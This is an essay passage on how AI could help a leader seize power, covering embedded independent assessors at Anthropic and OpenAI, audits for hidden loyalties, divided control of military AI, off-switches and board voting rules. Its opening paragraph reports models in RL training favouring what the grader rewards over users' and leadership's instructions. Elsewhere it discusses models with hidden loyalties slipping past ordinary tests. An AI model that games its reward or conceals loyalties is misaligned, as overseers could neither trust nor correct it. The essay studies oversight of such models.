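Leaders can't take a model's obedience for granted either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on models undergoing reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. As training went on, the models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A would-be autocrat couldn't fully trust such a model, but the public couldn't rely on it to refuse him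 on principle, especially if he controlled the grading.

### Letting others see what the leader is doing

Some proposed safeguards improve monitoring. Forethought recommends that companies log how people use their AI systems, review the logs for signs of tampering, and have the models audited for hidden loyalties. The auditors would need access to a model's inner workings and training data, and ideally to the code behind them, because a model with a hidden loyalty may pass ordinary tests.

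Outside assessors began working inside two leading developers in late 2026. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and has no veto over what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The published terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably.

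| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed areas; must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff it hasn't approved | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact confidential material but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |

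Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

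Redactions can leave outsiders in the position of allies who can't check the ruler's accounts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same one. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

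Assessors can still disagree with the company in public. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models to be low, and METR agreed. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These arrangements may help a board most by giving it a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had to rely on two of Altman's own executives for information. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can complain directly to the committee about access.

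The assessors mainly study models, however, and a power grab also involves the people who instruct them. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes Apollo's task as assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might not be working against the intentions of the person in charge. Tests for concealed aims could still catch it by accident, but auditors looking for hidden loyalties would have to check whose intentions the model serves.

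Developers also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says its new programme meets its commitments under the accord, and he finds the claim plausible.

An audit could be anything from a brief review to months of work inside the company. AVERI, an auditing organisation that launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance to distinguish between audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Even a thorough audit would have limited effect at SpaceX, because the directors couldn't dismiss Elon Musk over its findings without his votes.

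### Keeping power divided

Other safeguards are meant to stop one person from gaining too much power in the first place. Forethought proposes that no individual should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Armies could require several officials to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, or they could divide the weapons into small groups, each commanded by a different officer. They should also buy from several independent developers so that one compromised supplier can't control the whole force.

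Within a company, separate teams could run different stages of development, and several people could review every change to the code. Forethought also wants employees to keep some influence over development after AI systems become able to replace them. Leaders used to be checked by their need for people, such as generals, who could refuse to help. These rules would deliberately recreate that check by requiring leaders to get approval from officials who could also refuse.

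An approval rule protects the power-sharing bargain only if the leader can't appoint all the approvers or bypass them. Saddam Hussein staffed the security services with men who owed him their careers, and a chief executive could choose reviewers in the same way. Stalin kept the Politburo's written rules but ignored them.

Sharing access to strong AI systems also divides power, but it can give more people dangerous tools. Forethought would share some abilities more widely than others. Advice on strategy could usually go to the public. The ability to do AI research should go to employees and auditors, so that they can detect tampering. Several government bodies should oversee weapons research, without spreading it widely. Systems that can find software flaws should go first to the people who protect critical computers.

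In 2026, Anthropic similarly gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding such flaws, so that they could repair their systems. This spread a defensive advantage beyond Anthropic, but Anthropic alone decided who received it.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, but still favors them for several reasons. A government can't rewrite its contract with a developer without the developer's agreement, and other powerful people would resist losing their access. Some leaders might plan a takeover only if an easy opportunity arose. Forethought adds that everyone has an interest in preventing a takeover, since nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt one.

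The last of these reasons is the weakest, because some people already know they are unusually well placed. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have voting control of their companies, and a sitting president commands an army. Such people may still fear one another, which would give them a reason to accept limits that also bind their rivals.

In Sudduth's model of purges, allies wait when they expect to be stronger later, but employees whose work AI is taking over should expect to be weaker. They have the most power to demand auditors, approval rules or seats on a committee while the company still depends on their work. But Boix and Svolik warn that a ruler may abandon such institutions once his allies weaken. Employees would therefore need terms that outsiders can enforce.

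### Making a dismissal take effect

Monitoring and divided control help only if someone can act on them. Forethought recommends strong, independent boards and security measures that restrict even the most senior executives. It also suggests that autonomous weapons have off-switches that don't rely on the AI system's own judgement. The same idea could apply when a company's board dismisses its chief executive. The AI systems should stop taking that person's instructions, and nobody should be able to keep a private copy of the systems or secret access to them.

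Automation could strengthen a board if the AI systems obey whoever lawfully holds the chief executive's post. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but couldn't make anyone work for his replacements. If such systems had done most of the work, the threat of a mass resignation would have mattered much less. If the systems had obeyed Altman personally, the directors would have been even weaker than they were.

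AI reduces the influence of people whose only power is to withhold their work and increases the influence of whoever controls the systems, who is not necessarily the leader. At OpenAI that could be the board, provided it can cut off the chief executive's access, while at SpaceX it would almost certainly be Musk.

### The same tools in the wrong hands

Anything that makes a leader easy to remove also helps a faction with bad aims. Directors who can cut off a dangerous chief executive within minutes can also cut off one who is stopping them from misusing AI. Requiring more votes makes both wrongful and justified removals harder.

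Suppose a board has nine directors. Each has a 70% chance of voting to remove a leader who should go, and a 20% chance of voting to remove one who should stay. The table compares three voting rules. In the last column, four of the nine form a faction that always votes to remove a good leader, while the other five judge for themselves.

| Votes needed | Chance of removing a bad leader | Chance of removing a good leader | Chance of removing a good leader when four directors form a faction |
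|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 99% | 26% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% | 67% |
| 7 | 46% | 0.03% | 6% |

A simple majority works well when the directors judge independently, but a faction of four needs to persuade only one more director. Requiring seven votes largely stops the faction, but it also keeps a bad leader in place more than half the time. The percentages are invented, but every voting rule involves this trade-off. Real directors may also rely on the same faulty evidence, which has much the same effect as a faction.

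Until now, staff have provided a second safeguard against a bad decision by the board. At OpenAI, they overturned Sam Altman's dismissal within days. They either rescued the company or protected a leader who should have gone, depending on whether the directors were right about him. If AI systems can keep a company running without its staff, the board's vote may become final, leaving nobody inside the company able to reverse a mistake.

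Good monitoring can ease the trade-off, because directors with better evidence are more likely to remove a bad leader and less likely to remove a good one. If each director voted correctly 90% of the time, a rule requiring seven of nine votes would remove a bad leader 95% of the time. But better evidence wouldn't stop directors from removing a leader they knew was good but wanted gone.

A company could also limit the danger by separating the power to stop a leader from the power to take his place. Ben Ali arranged the finding that Bourguiba was unfit and became president the same morning. A majority of a company's directors could be allowed to suspend the chief executive's access to the strongest AI systems, while a second, independent body would have to approve access for anyone else. Plotters could then stop the leader without gaining control. They could still do harm, for example by shutting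 down systems that a hospital or an army relied on, and a long suspension could leave the company behind its rivals. Either harm would usually be easier to repair than a transfer of control to people whom nobody could remove.
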